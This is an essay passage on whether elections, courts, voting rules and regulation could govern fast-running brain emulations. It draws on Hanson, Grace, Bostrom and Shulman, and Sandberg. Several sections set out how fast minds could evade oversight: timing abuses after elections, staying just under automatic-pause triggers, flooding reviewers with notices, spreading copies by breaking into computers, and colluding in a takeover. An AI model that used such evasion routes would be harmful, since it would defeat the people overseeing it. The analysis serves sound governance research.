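| Weight of the next election, *r* = 3% | 0.89 | 0.30 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| Weight of the next election, *r* = 0.03% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Clock time before the vote at which the weight reaches half, *r* = 3% | 23 years | 2.3 years | 12 weeks | 8 days |

For an emulated official running at ten times human speed with a 3% discount rate, the election has about a third of the weight it has for a human official. Tripling the value of the office would make up the difference. At 100 times human speed, the office would have to be worth about 144,000 times as much.

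More frequent elections would work better than higher pay, but they would have to be very frequent. An official at a speedup of 100 would need an election every two weeks to face voters every four subjective years, and one at 1,000 would need an election every 35 hours. *December’s Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023) raises the question of whether terms of ten years or ten days would be better than present ones. At a speedup of 1,000, even a ten-day term would last 27 subjective years.

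A fast official with a fixed term could also choose when to misbehave. For an official running at 1,000 times human speed, the vote is a serious threat only in the last week or so of the term. The official could save every abuse for the week after an election, leaving voters almost four years to forget. Many studies, though not all, find that human voters judge incumbents mainly on the final year of the term.

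These results depend on several assumptions, most of all the discount rate, as with punishment. An official at a speedup of 100 with a discount rate of 0.03% cares about re-election as much as a human with a rate of 3%. With hyperbolic discounting at 3%, an election 4,000 subjective years away keeps about 0.8% of its weight, which would still deter petty abuses. The condition also leaves out conscience, and officials who care about the policy itself may behave well even with no election ahead.

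The models also assume that the official can stand again. If Hanson is right that minds must retire within a few subjective centuries, an official at 1,000 times human speed would retire a few months into the first term, so every term would be a last term. Voters might instead punish the official's clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one person, as they now punish a party for a leader who has already left. Hanson expects clans to act as units in politics and to care about their reputations.

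*Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (Gieczewski and Li, 2024) showed that voters do better with targets that grow more lenient over time than with the same target every term, which Ferejohn had thought was best. The prospect of easier terms makes the office more worth keeping, so the politician puts in more effort early on. For a fast official, those easier terms would be thousands of subjective years away and would add almost nothing to the value of keeping office.

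Elections also help voters select good people. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) treat this selection effect separately from discipline and propose a way to measure both. Selection can work even if the winner does not fear a distant vote, but only if the winner stays the kind of person voters chose. Nobody knows whether a mind would do so for 4,000 years.

Another option is to abolish election days. *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) describes systems in which people assign their votes to a representative and can transfer them at any time. Accountability would then be limited by how quickly voters notice an abuse. If they noticed one and withdrew their support within a week, an official running at 1,000 times human speed would have 19 subjective years before losing power. At a 3% discount rate, the threat of losing power would keep 56% of its weight, far more than under any fixed term in use today.

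### What voters could check

Suppose an official who runs at 1,000 times human speed makes one important decision each subjective working day, or 250 a subjective year. A four-year term would contain a million decisions. A voter who read about them for an hour a week, at a minute each, would cover about 1.2% of them. A legislative committee with fifty full-time investigators could spend 24 minutes on every decision, which may be enough. If the same committee had to watch a hundred such officials, it would have about 14 seconds for each decision.

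Random sampling would let human auditors estimate how corrupt an official was, however fast the official ran, provided the official could not alter the records. If 5% of an official's decisions were corrupt, a random sample of 1,000 would very probably contain between 35 and 65 corrupt ones, whether the official had made ten thousand decisions or ten million. But a sample of 1,000 has only one chance in a thousand of including a particular decision out of a million, such as a single order to tamper with the next election.

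Voters also have to judge the conditions an official faces. On the Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that an economy of emulations would double about every month, compared with every 15 years now, and that a typical emulation would experience about a century during each doubling. Over a four-year term, the economy would double 48 times if growth lasted that long, compared with growing by about a fifth at today's rate. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that the whole era might last only a year or two of clock time. It could then begin and end between two elections, before any candidate had campaigned on its events.

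### Laws that fall behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written extensively on the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the activity it governs. He says it arises because legislators write statutes around the technology of their day and the institutions that could update those statutes are slow.

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a well-known example of a law that outlasted its assumptions. Because storage was expensive, Congress assumed that people had abandoned any email left on a server for more than 180 days, and it let investigators obtain such mail without a warrant. The rule stayed in force decades after people began keeping their email for good. At a speedup of 1,000, emulated minds would experience forty years in about two weeks. Technology that depends on physical experiments would not advance by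 forty years' worth in that time, but software, contracts and financial schemes might.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also write in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades. Legislators have found ways to cope with this delay, but each has drawbacks.

Broad legal standards go out of date slowly. A statute that requires "reasonable care" needs no amendment when a new product appears. But nobody knows exactly what it forbids until a court decides a case, so broad standards leave judges, rather than legislators, to decide the specifics. While waiting for a ruling, fast minds might act for centuries of their own time without knowing the rule.

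Legislators can also delegate the details to an expert agency, which can usually act faster than they can. Voters then lose direct control because they cannot vote out a regulator, and the industry may gain influence over the people who oversee it. Courts also limit delegation, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended its forty-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. For an emulated mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, even the usual 30-day wait before a US rule takes effect lasts 82 subjective years.

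A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces a review and removes outdated rules, but it also lets good rules lapse when legislators deadlock. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired under a sunset clause in 2004. For fast minds, a yearly sunset would be far too slow to keep the law current, and a daily one would leave legislators no time for anything else. If a law lapsed for even a weekend before being renewed, the fastest minds would experience years without it.

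Emergency powers are the quickest of these tools because the executive can act first and explain later, but the country gives up debate beforehand and sometimes afterwards. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. The usual justification for emergency powers is that events are moving too fast to wait for the legislature to meet. If emulations ran at high speedups, that would be true every day, and the emergency would never end.

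Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that even quick lawmaking could hold autonomous AI to account. He argues that such systems fall outside legal categories such as intention and personhood, and that sanctions do not influence their behavior. His argument applies less well to an emulation, which would have human intentions and might fear a penalty as a person does.

### Who gains power when politics is slow

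Political theorists were writing about the speed of democracy long before anyone applied the subject to emulations. William Scheuerman argues that under liberal constitutions, legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge the past, and the executive acts in the present. When social and economic life speeds up, he argues, rules for the future go out of date sooner and verdicts on the past matter less, so power shifts towards the executive.

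Emulations might push this further than Scheuerman had in mind, because human presidents are slow too. If a president took one hour to sign an order, a mind at a speedup of 1,000 would have six subjective weeks to prepare for it. The pressure that now moves power from parliaments to presidents could then move it from presidents to fast officials or software.

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that democratic politics is falling behind markets and technology, which keep speeding up. Democratic decisions take time because people have to form opinions and reconcile them, and they take longer as a society becomes more diverse. As a result, politicians only react to change instead of directing it. Rosa was writing about humans, who all think at roughly the same speed. Applying his argument to emulated minds running a thousand times faster is an extrapolation, though it seems fairly clear that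 they would make the problem worse.

The political scientist Juan Linz described democracy as government *pro tempore* (for a limited time). Losers accept defeat partly because they can try again in a few years. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year term would last 4,000 subjective years. Human minorities have rebelled over much shorter exclusions from power, so fast minds on the losing side might have little reason to respect the result. Shorter terms would reduce their wait but exhaust human voters.

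### Waste and protection

Some of this slowness serves no purpose. *Reimagining Democracy* calls representative government a workaround for the difficulty of travel and communication in the eighteenth century. Choosing one person to go to "a single big room far away" made sense when citizens could not easily confer otherwise. The United States has already removed one such delay through a constitutional amendment, ratified in 1933, that moved the start of a new president's term from March, four months after the election, to January.

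Other delays protect people. *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2024) cites James Madison's 1787 arguments that representatives limit extremism by filtering popular opinion, and that distance makes it hard for people with extreme views to organise. Both effects partly depended on slow communication, and social media has weakened them. Some countries add delay on purpose. Sweden amends its constitution only after parliament has voted twice for the same text, with a general election in between, so that voters have time to object.

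A rough way to tell useful delays from wasteful ones is to ask whether a step would lose its value if the same people could do it instantly. Counting ballots, printing a bill and travelling to the capital would be just as useful if they were instant, but a cooling-off period would be useless because its purpose is to give people time to think, hear objections and change their minds. Abolishing the wasteful delays might shorten lawmaking from years to months, leaving only human thinking time. That would matter for a mind running at ten times human speed, but hardly at all for one running at 1,000 times.

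At a speedup of 1,000, emulated legislators could do a month's thinking in 44 minutes. But human citizens would then live under laws that had passed before they could hear of them, so the delay would protect only emulations.

### Counting the votes of fast minds

Legislators answer to voters whether they work at human speed or faster, and emulations make it hard to decide who should have the vote. Denying it to all emulations would be difficult to defend. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) accept that very alien minds might justifiably be treated differently, but they say this argument does not cover minds very similar to human ones, such as whole brain emulations.

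A million emulations running at 1,000 times human speed live through a billion subjective years in each clock year, as many as a billion humans do. In an electorate made up of these two groups, the emulations would have 0.1% of the votes if each mind had one vote, and 50% if votes were weighted by subjective time. If the computing power an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, the same hardware could instead run a billion emulations at human speed. The table compares three rules, assuming that all the emulations are copies of 1,000 people who are no longer biologically alive.

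| Rule | Emulations' share: 1 million at *s* = 1,000 | Emulations' share: 1 billion at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per running mind | 0.1% | 50% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 50% | 50% |
| One vote per original person | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Giving each running mind one vote would encourage people to copy themselves to win elections. Hanson thinks this would work badly but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. As the table shows, speed-weighting removes the advantage of running many slow copies instead of a few fast ones. Another argument for it is that faster minds have more at stake in each election. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion started by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether a mind running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since it would experience the next government's four-year term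 as 40 years.

Another commenter answered that if emulations can convert money into speed, this roughly means more power for the rich. Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise* objects even more strongly to giving minds that run 1,000 times faster 1,000 times the votes, and calls such proposals extremist. Present democracies do not weight votes by stakes either. A twenty-year-old has the same single vote as an eighty-year-old, although the twenty-year-old will live with most laws far longer.

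Speed-weighting would also need intrusive monitoring, as Hanson concedes. If officials measured speed only on election day, everyone who could afford it would rent faster hardware for the day. Officials would have to measure speed throughout the term on every computer able to run a mind, and check that nobody counted the same processor twice. Hanson made a similar point about minimum wages in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). He argued that inspectors might have to look inside every computer able to run a mind to stop a businessman from secretly staffing a firm with 10,000 copies of himself.

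His opponent in that debate, the bioethicist James Hughes, wondered whether a clan of copies should count as one very rich individual or as a vast number of very poor ones. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, "one based on personalities and the other on bodies". If a billion slow copies of 1,000 people had half the seats in the chamber of bodies, they could block laws there but could not pass any without human support in the chamber of personalities. The scheme accounts for copying but not speed, so a million fast emulations would have almost no power in either chamber. A second chamber would also slow lawmaking. Hughes offered the idea tentatively and said he found the whole prospect troubling.

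Roger Dearnaley proposes "one upload, one vote" in *3. Uploading*. The vote belongs to the original biological person, and all later copies share it. Copying therefore wins no extra votes, and election officials can count voters from birth records. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule, under which anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. But two copies that have lived apart for a thousand subjective years would still share one vote, even though they may agree on nothing. Each would also have less voting power than a human who experiences far less time under the same law.

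Several commenters in *Ideas wanted* looked for a compromise. One would give new copies the vote only after they have had time to diverge, much as children wait 18 years. For a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, an 18-year wait would take under seven days if measured in subjective time, but 18,000 subjective years if measured in clock time. Another commenter pointed out that designers could make emulations that do not diverge at all.

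In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. They add that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies to remove the incentive to make them.

Dearnaley's rule is the safest of these for humans who want to keep control through the ballot, but it is also the hardest to ask emulations to accept. In the example, minds that experience half of all subjective time would have a millionth of the vote, and they could plan 1,000 times faster than the people outvoting them.

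### Fast rulers

Hanson expects strong central rule to be easier among emulations. Human rulers depend on subordinates, partly because nobody can read everything. If 1,000 officials each send a daily report that takes half an hour to read, a ruler at human speed needs 500 hours to read one day's reports, while a ruler running 1,000 times faster needs half an hour.

Rulers also need subordinates they can trust, but subordinates have ambitions of their own. An emulated ruler could fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of itself, which Hanson calls "spurs", each started for one task and then ended or retired. The ruler could also reassure doubters without revealing secrets. A copy of the ruler would explain everything to a copy of the doubter inside a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a "safe". The only output would be a yes or no from the doubter's copy.

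Bostrom and Shulman likewise warn that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow, and so less dependent on the goodwill of the elite or the public. A fast ruler with a fixed term would have thousands of subjective years to find a way to stay in power beyond it. Linz's limit on government would then depend on human officials noticing the attempt in time.

Fast rulers might not be secure. Rivals could run fast too, and Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate politics, with high costs from lobbying and constant change. A ruler whose soldiers and tax collectors are human would still have to wait for them to carry out each order. But instability would also endanger humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive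 an implausible number of them. At a speedup of 1,000, one revolution per subjective century would mean ten per clock year.

### Software that guesses what voters want

Edelman and colleagues give an example of what slow democracy might miss. A powerful company's AI wins official approval for a construction scheme, and many residents have to move away before they can object democratically. One proposed remedy is a software regulator that would learn from people's stated preferences and guess which actions they would approve, so it could respond to the company without waiting for a poll. A more individual version would give every citizen a software delegate to vote on each bill.

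The paper presents this as only part of a solution. It says that software that extrapolates from earlier preferences lacks accountability, and that existing methods assume preferences stay fixed when circumstances change. The electoral models show why the lack of accountability is hard to fix. Elected officials behave well partly to keep their office. Voters could replace a prediction program, but the threat of replacement would not improve its conduct in the meantime, because it has no career to lose.

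Their own proposal is to model the reasons behind people's preferences. In a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant might begin with a slogan or a Bible verse. The interviewer then asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, and they might mention whether the girl could consult a mentor with more life experience. Other participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one such value instead of another in that situation. Software combines these judgments into a graph and identifies the values judged wisest overall. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

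Edelman and colleagues hope that software representatives could use such graphs to negotiate with fast-acting AI in real time and give reasons that people could audit. The interviews tested much less, since participants judged questions they could understand and no opponent was trying to exploit their answers. After one clock year, a software regulator of emulations at a speedup of 1,000 would be relying on interviews that were a thousand subjective years old, and it would often face practices that no voter had heard of. Even at 99% accuracy, it would get 10,000 of every million decisions wrong, and fast minds could search for proposals that it would approve by mistake. Human auditors could sample its decisions, as they could with a fast official, and voters could withdraw its authority, but only after the decisions had taken effect.

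## Why fast minds might still obey a slow legal system

People mostly obey the law for reasons more immediate than a distant penalty. They have to deal with each other again tomorrow, and they need things that other people control. Emulations might have the same reasons, however slowly human officials work. In the models of deterrence and re-election, a distant penalty is the only thing that restrains a fast mind.

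### Retiring among faster minds

Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about whether future machines share human values and more about whether they share human law. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees live on savings instead of selling their labour, so the locals' values don't matter much to them as long as the locals respect those savings. He thought humans could live comfortably on their property if far more capable minds kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

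For this to work, humans must own something when the transition begins and then keep it. *Superintelligence 18*, from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, argues that humans with some capital would do quite well unless others stole it or manoeuvred it away from them, or the human population grew too much. The fast minds must also need law, and none of them can be strong enough to ignore it. Above all, they must rely on the same law that protects humans, so that robbing humans would damage something the fast minds need.

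Emulations would probably need law. The announcement of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), ties the value of law to limits on how much information people can hold, how impartial they can be, and how well they can coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value law. An emulation would think faster than a human, but it would still be biased and have trouble coordinating with many others.

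In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted a day after his original argument, Hanson asked why majorities so rarely turn on weak minorities. Everyone else could seize retirees' savings, for instance, but this would be hard to organise and would make the next such attack easier, so each attacker would fear being the next victim. A minority with friends and customers throughout society would also hear of the plan early and fight it.

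One commenter replied that emulations would coordinate several thousand times faster than humans, so the plan would be under way before humans heard of it. Even at a speedup of 1,000, a conspiracy that takes a subjective year to organise takes less than nine hours of clock time.

Katja Grace, who at first doubted Hanson's claim, explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* why law might hold even if the victims notice nothing. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the weaker party against anyone who tries to dominate it. To break that commitment, someone must recruit a majority in secret, and every potential recruit can report the plot and risks punishment for keeping quiet. Among emulations, the potential recruits would be other fast minds, who would hear of the plot at their own speed, so the law could protect humans' property even if no human noticed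 the threat.

Grace also considers whether law depends on compassion and conformity, which an artificial mind might lack. Emulations would start with both. They might also have a selfish reason to protect slow minds. Hanson expects emulations to retire onto slow, cheap hardware, so many fast workers could expect to become slow property owners surrounded by faster minds, as humans would be. Robbing humans would set a precedent that threatened the workers' own property in retirement. This reason is weaker for the short-lived copies he expects to do most of the work, since many would end the same day they were created.

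### A separate law for fast minds

Hanson's argument is weakest on whether humans and emulations would keep sharing the same law. Two firms run by emulations at 1,000 times human speed could not wait centuries of subjective time for a ruling on a late delivery. They would want one within minutes of clock time and would look for someone fast enough to give it. A commenter on one of Hanson's posts predicted that advanced AIs would live apart from humans for efficiency and invent institutions that humans would find very hard to join.

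Human merchants already take many disputes to private arbitrators, partly because courts are slow. Arbitration has not replaced public law, because a winner may still need a court to seize the loser's property. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. Similarly, fast minds could use their own tribunals but still depend on slower courts to enforce claims to land, power stations and computers. This reason to respect human courts would last only while humans controlled those assets.

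In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends that humans and machines use "the same (or at least similar) institutions" to keep the peace, which allows for some separation. But similar institutions could diverge. A tribunal running at 1,000 times human speed could build up a thousand subjective years of precedent in one clock year. Even if it started from human property law, human owners would soon depend on rules that no human had read.

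Grace warns that it would be "terrible" to give humans and machines different laws or separate systems from the start. A clear boundary lets potential attackers guess which side everyone else will take, which makes joining an attack less risky. It also makes the attack look like a special case, so the attackers worry less about being attacked next. She would prefer a wide range of machines and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendship across the groups.

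Speed could create such a boundary, or several. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and cities might divide into districts by speed. Several boundaries would probably be safer for humans than one, because if minds at 512 times human speed began robbing humans, minds at eight times human speed would have reason to wonder whether they were next.

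### Concentrated power and repeated risks

Another commenter thought Hanson had misunderstood what people fear from machines, which is rule by a single central power. The commenter argued that elites have always cheated when nobody could stop them, and that competition among rivals restrained them better than goodwill did. On this view, a shared law would protect humans only if it also kept power dispersed.

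Grace argues that three agents who are together as powerful as everyone else can organise a takeover much more easily than millions of people can. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members know each other very well. If these clans had equal power and each acted as a unit, 501 of them would make a majority, and that is few enough to negotiate in a way that millions cannot. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, he also calls civilization especially vulnerable to collapse or "a central power grab" during the transition to emulations.

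Commenters also disputed how rare attacks on minorities are. One cited a database in which about two wars begin each year and estimated that governments killed perhaps 250 million people in the twentieth century. This commenter thought the figures broadly supported Hanson, because violence was a small risk for most people compared with disease. Another objected that even a rare event matters if it exterminates humans, since it has to happen only once.

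Hanson said he was not offering guarantees, but even a small risk becomes serious if it recurs in subjective time. Suppose the fast minds' legal order has a 1% chance of collapsing in each subjective century. Over a human retirement of 30 clock years, the chance of at least one collapse is 3% if the minds run at 10 times human speed, 26% at 100 times and 95% at 1,000 times. The risk would be much lower if most collapses needed physical causes that develop in clock time, such as armies or shortages.

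### Work that thinking cannot hurry

Concrete sets and ships cross oceans at the same speed whoever ordered them. A one-month construction job lasts about 83 subjective years for a mind at a speedup of 1,000. If a project needs an amount of thinking *M* and then an amount of physical work or waiting *P*, its total clock time is

*M*/*s* + *P*.

A project that needs a year of design and a month of building takes 13 months at human speed. If the minds doing the design run 1,000 times faster, the design takes about nine hours, but the building still takes a month, so the project takes at least a month however fast the minds run.

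Hanson therefore thinks that faster minds would not by themselves raise economic growth much. Even transport across a city would seem very slow to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, and this would encourage local production and strongly discourage space travel.

Emulations would also need chips, electricity and cooling to run. Hanson expects most of them to live in a few dense cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could destroy the whole population. Emulations would therefore have good reason to avoid war with anyone who controlled such weapons or the power supply. But these threats are unsuited to everyday law enforcement, because bombing a city would be out of all proportion to a crime like embezzlement, and cutting off a data centre would stop innocent minds along with the guilty one.

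Physical work might also become faster. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods. An economy growing that fast might take weeks to build a plant that takes years today. He also calculates that the natural body for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would be about a millimetre tall. Machines of that size could do delicate work at close to the mind's speed, but they could not make a cargo ship arrive sooner.

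### Which harms leave time to respond

An institution can prevent harm if it can notice the harmful act, decide what to do and intervene before the act is complete. Planning inside a computer may leave no outward sign, so the institution may be able to respond only during the physical or public part of the act. The table gives rough estimates for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, assuming factories and human institutions work at about their present pace.

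| Harm | Clock time for the visible part | Clock time to respond | Could a human institution stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large weapons plant | Months to years | Weeks to months | Often, if it can inspect the site and use force |
| Moving money through banks that hold suspicious payments | Hours to days | Hours to days | Often |
| Moving money through instant payments or automated trading | Seconds | Hours to days | Rarely, though it might recover some money |
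| Breaking into computers | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | Rarely |
| Persuading a large public | Days to months | Days to months | Partly |
| Persuading one official | Minutes to hours | Days or more | Rarely |

Large industrial plants are hard to hide. An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, while it was still under construction. International inspectors visited in early 2003, and enrichment there reached reactor grade only in 2006. Other governments had years to respond but did not stop the programme. A fast mind could use the same years to prepare legal defences and cover stories.

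Banks can catch thefts because many payments pass through several institutions that can hold them. In February 2016, thieves ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. Banks stopped most of the transfers, but $81 million reached the Philippines. The thieves had struck just before a weekend, when people who might have noticed were off work, and a fast mind could plan around office hours far more thoroughly.

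Attacks on computers can spread faster than people can respond, even when the attacker thinks at human speed. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, although a patch had been available for six months. Emulations could also find new flaws faster. A search that takes a human expert six months of pure thought would take an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human about four and a half hours, if the computers being tested could respond quickly enough.

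Persuasion is slower because people listen and change their minds at human speed. But a fast mind could hold hundreds of conversations at once and think carefully about each reply while the other person was still talking. Rivals and journalists could answer a long public campaign, but they might never hear about a private conversation with an official. Courts could do little about either if the persuasion was lawful.

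A mind that did not want to wait to build its own factory could try to hack the control system of someone else's. Physical bottlenecks therefore offer much less protection if computers are insecure.

### Who controls the processors

An emulation needs processors to stay alive, to run faster and to make copies of itself. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether owners can enforce their property rights in processing time. Emulation should be comparatively safe if they can, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

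If property rights are enforceable, an emulation that wants more processors has to pay for them. Its income limits its growth, its rental contracts leave records, and a court can order the owner of the hardware to cut it off. The court can do this without understanding the emulation's thoughts or persuading it to obey.

Theft would remove all these limits. If an emulation running at a speedup of 1,000 needed one subjective month to break into a suitable computer and start a copy there, and each copy did the same, the number of copies would double every 44 minutes. One copy could become about a thousand in a little over seven hours. Governments would also have a strong motive to seize each other's processors, because a captured data centre could run emulated engineers, spies or military planners.

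Emulations would have their own reasons to want secure computers. Hanson expects most of them to fear that someone will steal a copy of their minds and enslave or torture it. He thinks surveillance, operating systems and tiny physical identity tags could protect property better than current methods. But a shared interest in security does not guarantee it, because a thief might need only one undiscovered flaw.

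Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to publishing emulation technology. Openness should make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

### Arriving while processors are slow

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg had explained the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If researchers lack only computing power, they will run the first human-level mind as soon as computers are barely powerful enough. There will be little spare hardware for extra copies or higher speeds, so growth will have to wait for more chips. But if they lack scientific understanding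 while computers keep improving, then by the time they make the breakthrough there will already be enough hardware to run many fast minds, a surplus called a hardware overhang.

There would also be more warning if hardware were the last obstacle to emulating a human. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, notes that emulations of smaller animals would show that the method works before anyone could afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience were the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after most people had stopped paying attention to the field.

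Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures, using his own guesses about scanning, neuroscience and computing costs. Among those in which emulation arrived, hardware was the last obstacle in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older set of data on computer performance, the shares were 32%, 51% and 17%. He also calculated how many human-speed emulations a million dollars of computing could run when emulation first arrived. When hardware was the last obstacle, the number was between a thousandth and one. In the other cases it was sometimes in the billions, although he doubted how much weight such extreme results deserve.

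Hanson also thinks the transition would be least disruptive if computing power matured last and most disruptive if brain-cell modelling matured last. He therefore favours speeding up cell modelling most and scanning to a lesser extent, and he weakly favours delaying computing technology.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, concludes that human emulations, if they ever exist, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). This forecast is discouraging because either case would leave more time for surplus hardware to build up.

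Hardware is still a serious limit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if it ran continuously. It would also need about 20,000 top-end processors, so few places could secretly run a stolen copy. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the annual cost would fall to about $1.4 million after twenty years. An emulation that arrived then would still be expensive and probably slow. But with each further decade of delay, the same budget could run 16 times as many emulations, or run the same number 16 times as fast if the hardware allowed it.

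## Slowing or pausing emulations so that human procedures can keep up

An emulation needs processors to think, so a government that controls the processors could slow it down. Courts could still cope with minds running at about ten times human speed. Governments could use speed caps and hardware licences to slow emulations to about that speed, or they could let emulations run fast and impose waiting periods and automatic pauses at important moments.

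### Speed caps and licensed hardware

A speed cap is a legal limit on how fast an emulation may run. A legislature would set it, and the companies that run data centres would apply it, much as employers withhold income tax. The limit would have to apply over short periods. If the law capped only the yearly average at ten times human speed, an emulation could use up its ten subjective years in under four days at a speedup of 1,000 and be switched off for the rest of the year. During those four days, the courts would be as slow relative to it as they would be without a cap.

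A speed cap also doesn't limit how many copies a company can run. A company barred from running one emulated engineer at 1,000 times human speed could run a hundred copies at ten times human speed, and together they could file as many complaints as the faster engineer.

Inspectors would struggle to measure an emulation's speed from outside. A thousand emulations at human speed and one running 1,000 times faster would use about the same amount of electricity, so inspectors would have to check what the machines were running.

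Governments could instead license the hardware. Anyone who made, sold or owned machines able to run an emulation would have to register them and admit inspectors. Manufacturers might also limit emulation speed by slowing the connections between processors. An emulation running at ten times human speed has ten microseconds for each step. If messages between processors took longer than that, the emulation could not reach that speed, however many processors its owner added. But slow connections would also hold back weather forecasting and other scientific work, and the limit would fail once a whole emulation fitted on a single chip.

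Licensing would work best while emulations were expensive, because a mind that fills 20,000 top-end processors is harder to hide than one that runs on an office computer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It also reports on hearings at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips reportedly diverted to China through another company. He said he had not known. Hardware controls can evidently be evaded even when a few firms make nearly all the hardware.

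### Waiting periods and automatic pauses

A waiting period lets an emulation run at full speed but delays the effect of its decisions. US law already requires one for large mergers. The companies notify two federal agencies and generally wait 30 days before they complete the deal. A waiting period for emulations might cover buying a power station, taking control of a bank or starting thousands of copies. The registry or agency that gives the act legal force would hold it until the period ended.

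Requiring notice and a waiting period works only for acts that need somebody else's cooperation, because a mind that breaks into a computer can do so without filing a notice. A mind could also split one large purchase into many small ones that fall below the threshold, or hide a harmful notice among harmless ones. Suppose officials can read 1,000 notices during the waiting period and a fast mind files 100,000. If the officials choose at random, each notice has a 1% chance of being read. The other 99,000 go through unread if silence counts as consent. If every notice needs approval instead, the backlog holds up everyone else's business.

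An automatic pause stops an emulation when a set condition is met, without waiting for a human decision. A regulator would choose the condition, such as money leaving an account above a certain rate or the number of copies doubling within an hour, and data-centre operators would install the switch. Because software applies the pause, it can take effect as quickly as a fast emulation can act. But an emulation that knows the condition can stay just short of meeting it, and a competitor can trigger the pause deliberately.

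False alarms would also take up much of an emulation's running time if a human had to review each one. Suppose an emulation at a speedup of 1,000 sets off one false alarm per subjective month, and each review takes a clock day. The emulation would run for about 44 minutes and then pause for 24 hours, averaging only about 30 times human speed. An operator who lost that much work would press for a less sensitive alarm or a shorter review.

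### Hanson and Hughes on evasion

Hanson and Hughes argued over regulation of this kind by email in March and April 2006. Hughes said that if the economy began to double every couple of weeks, he would favour strong regulation to slow the transition. He called a rapid transition "both dangerous and anti-democratic", and he feared that elites unaccountable to voters would decide everyone's future. He was willing to limit how many copies people could make, and he suggested a law requiring emulations to spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves instead of on paid work.

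Hanson answered that the further a rule moves people from what they would otherwise do, the more they gain by evading it. In his example, the hardware for one more emulation costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them lawfully would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers.

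Ordinary fines would have trouble deterring someone who stood to gain $990,000 a year. If inspectors had a 1% chance of catching John each year, the fine would have to exceed $99 million, far more than such a business could pay. With a 50% chance, a fine of about $2 million would be enough. So the law depends on a high rate of detection, and nobody inside the firm would help inspectors, since John's copies have no complaint against him. Inspectors would therefore have to examine every capable computer, as Hanson argued, or accurately estimate how many people it takes to make a given product. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation holding wages at more than ten times their unregulated level.

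Hughes replied that employers already evade minimum-wage laws and that governments should respond by enforcing them better. He hoped that technology would make enforcement cheap, as automatic cameras might for speeding, and wanted voters to decide how much surveillance to accept. Hanson said that a single "free wage zone" would undo the rule, so enforcement would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

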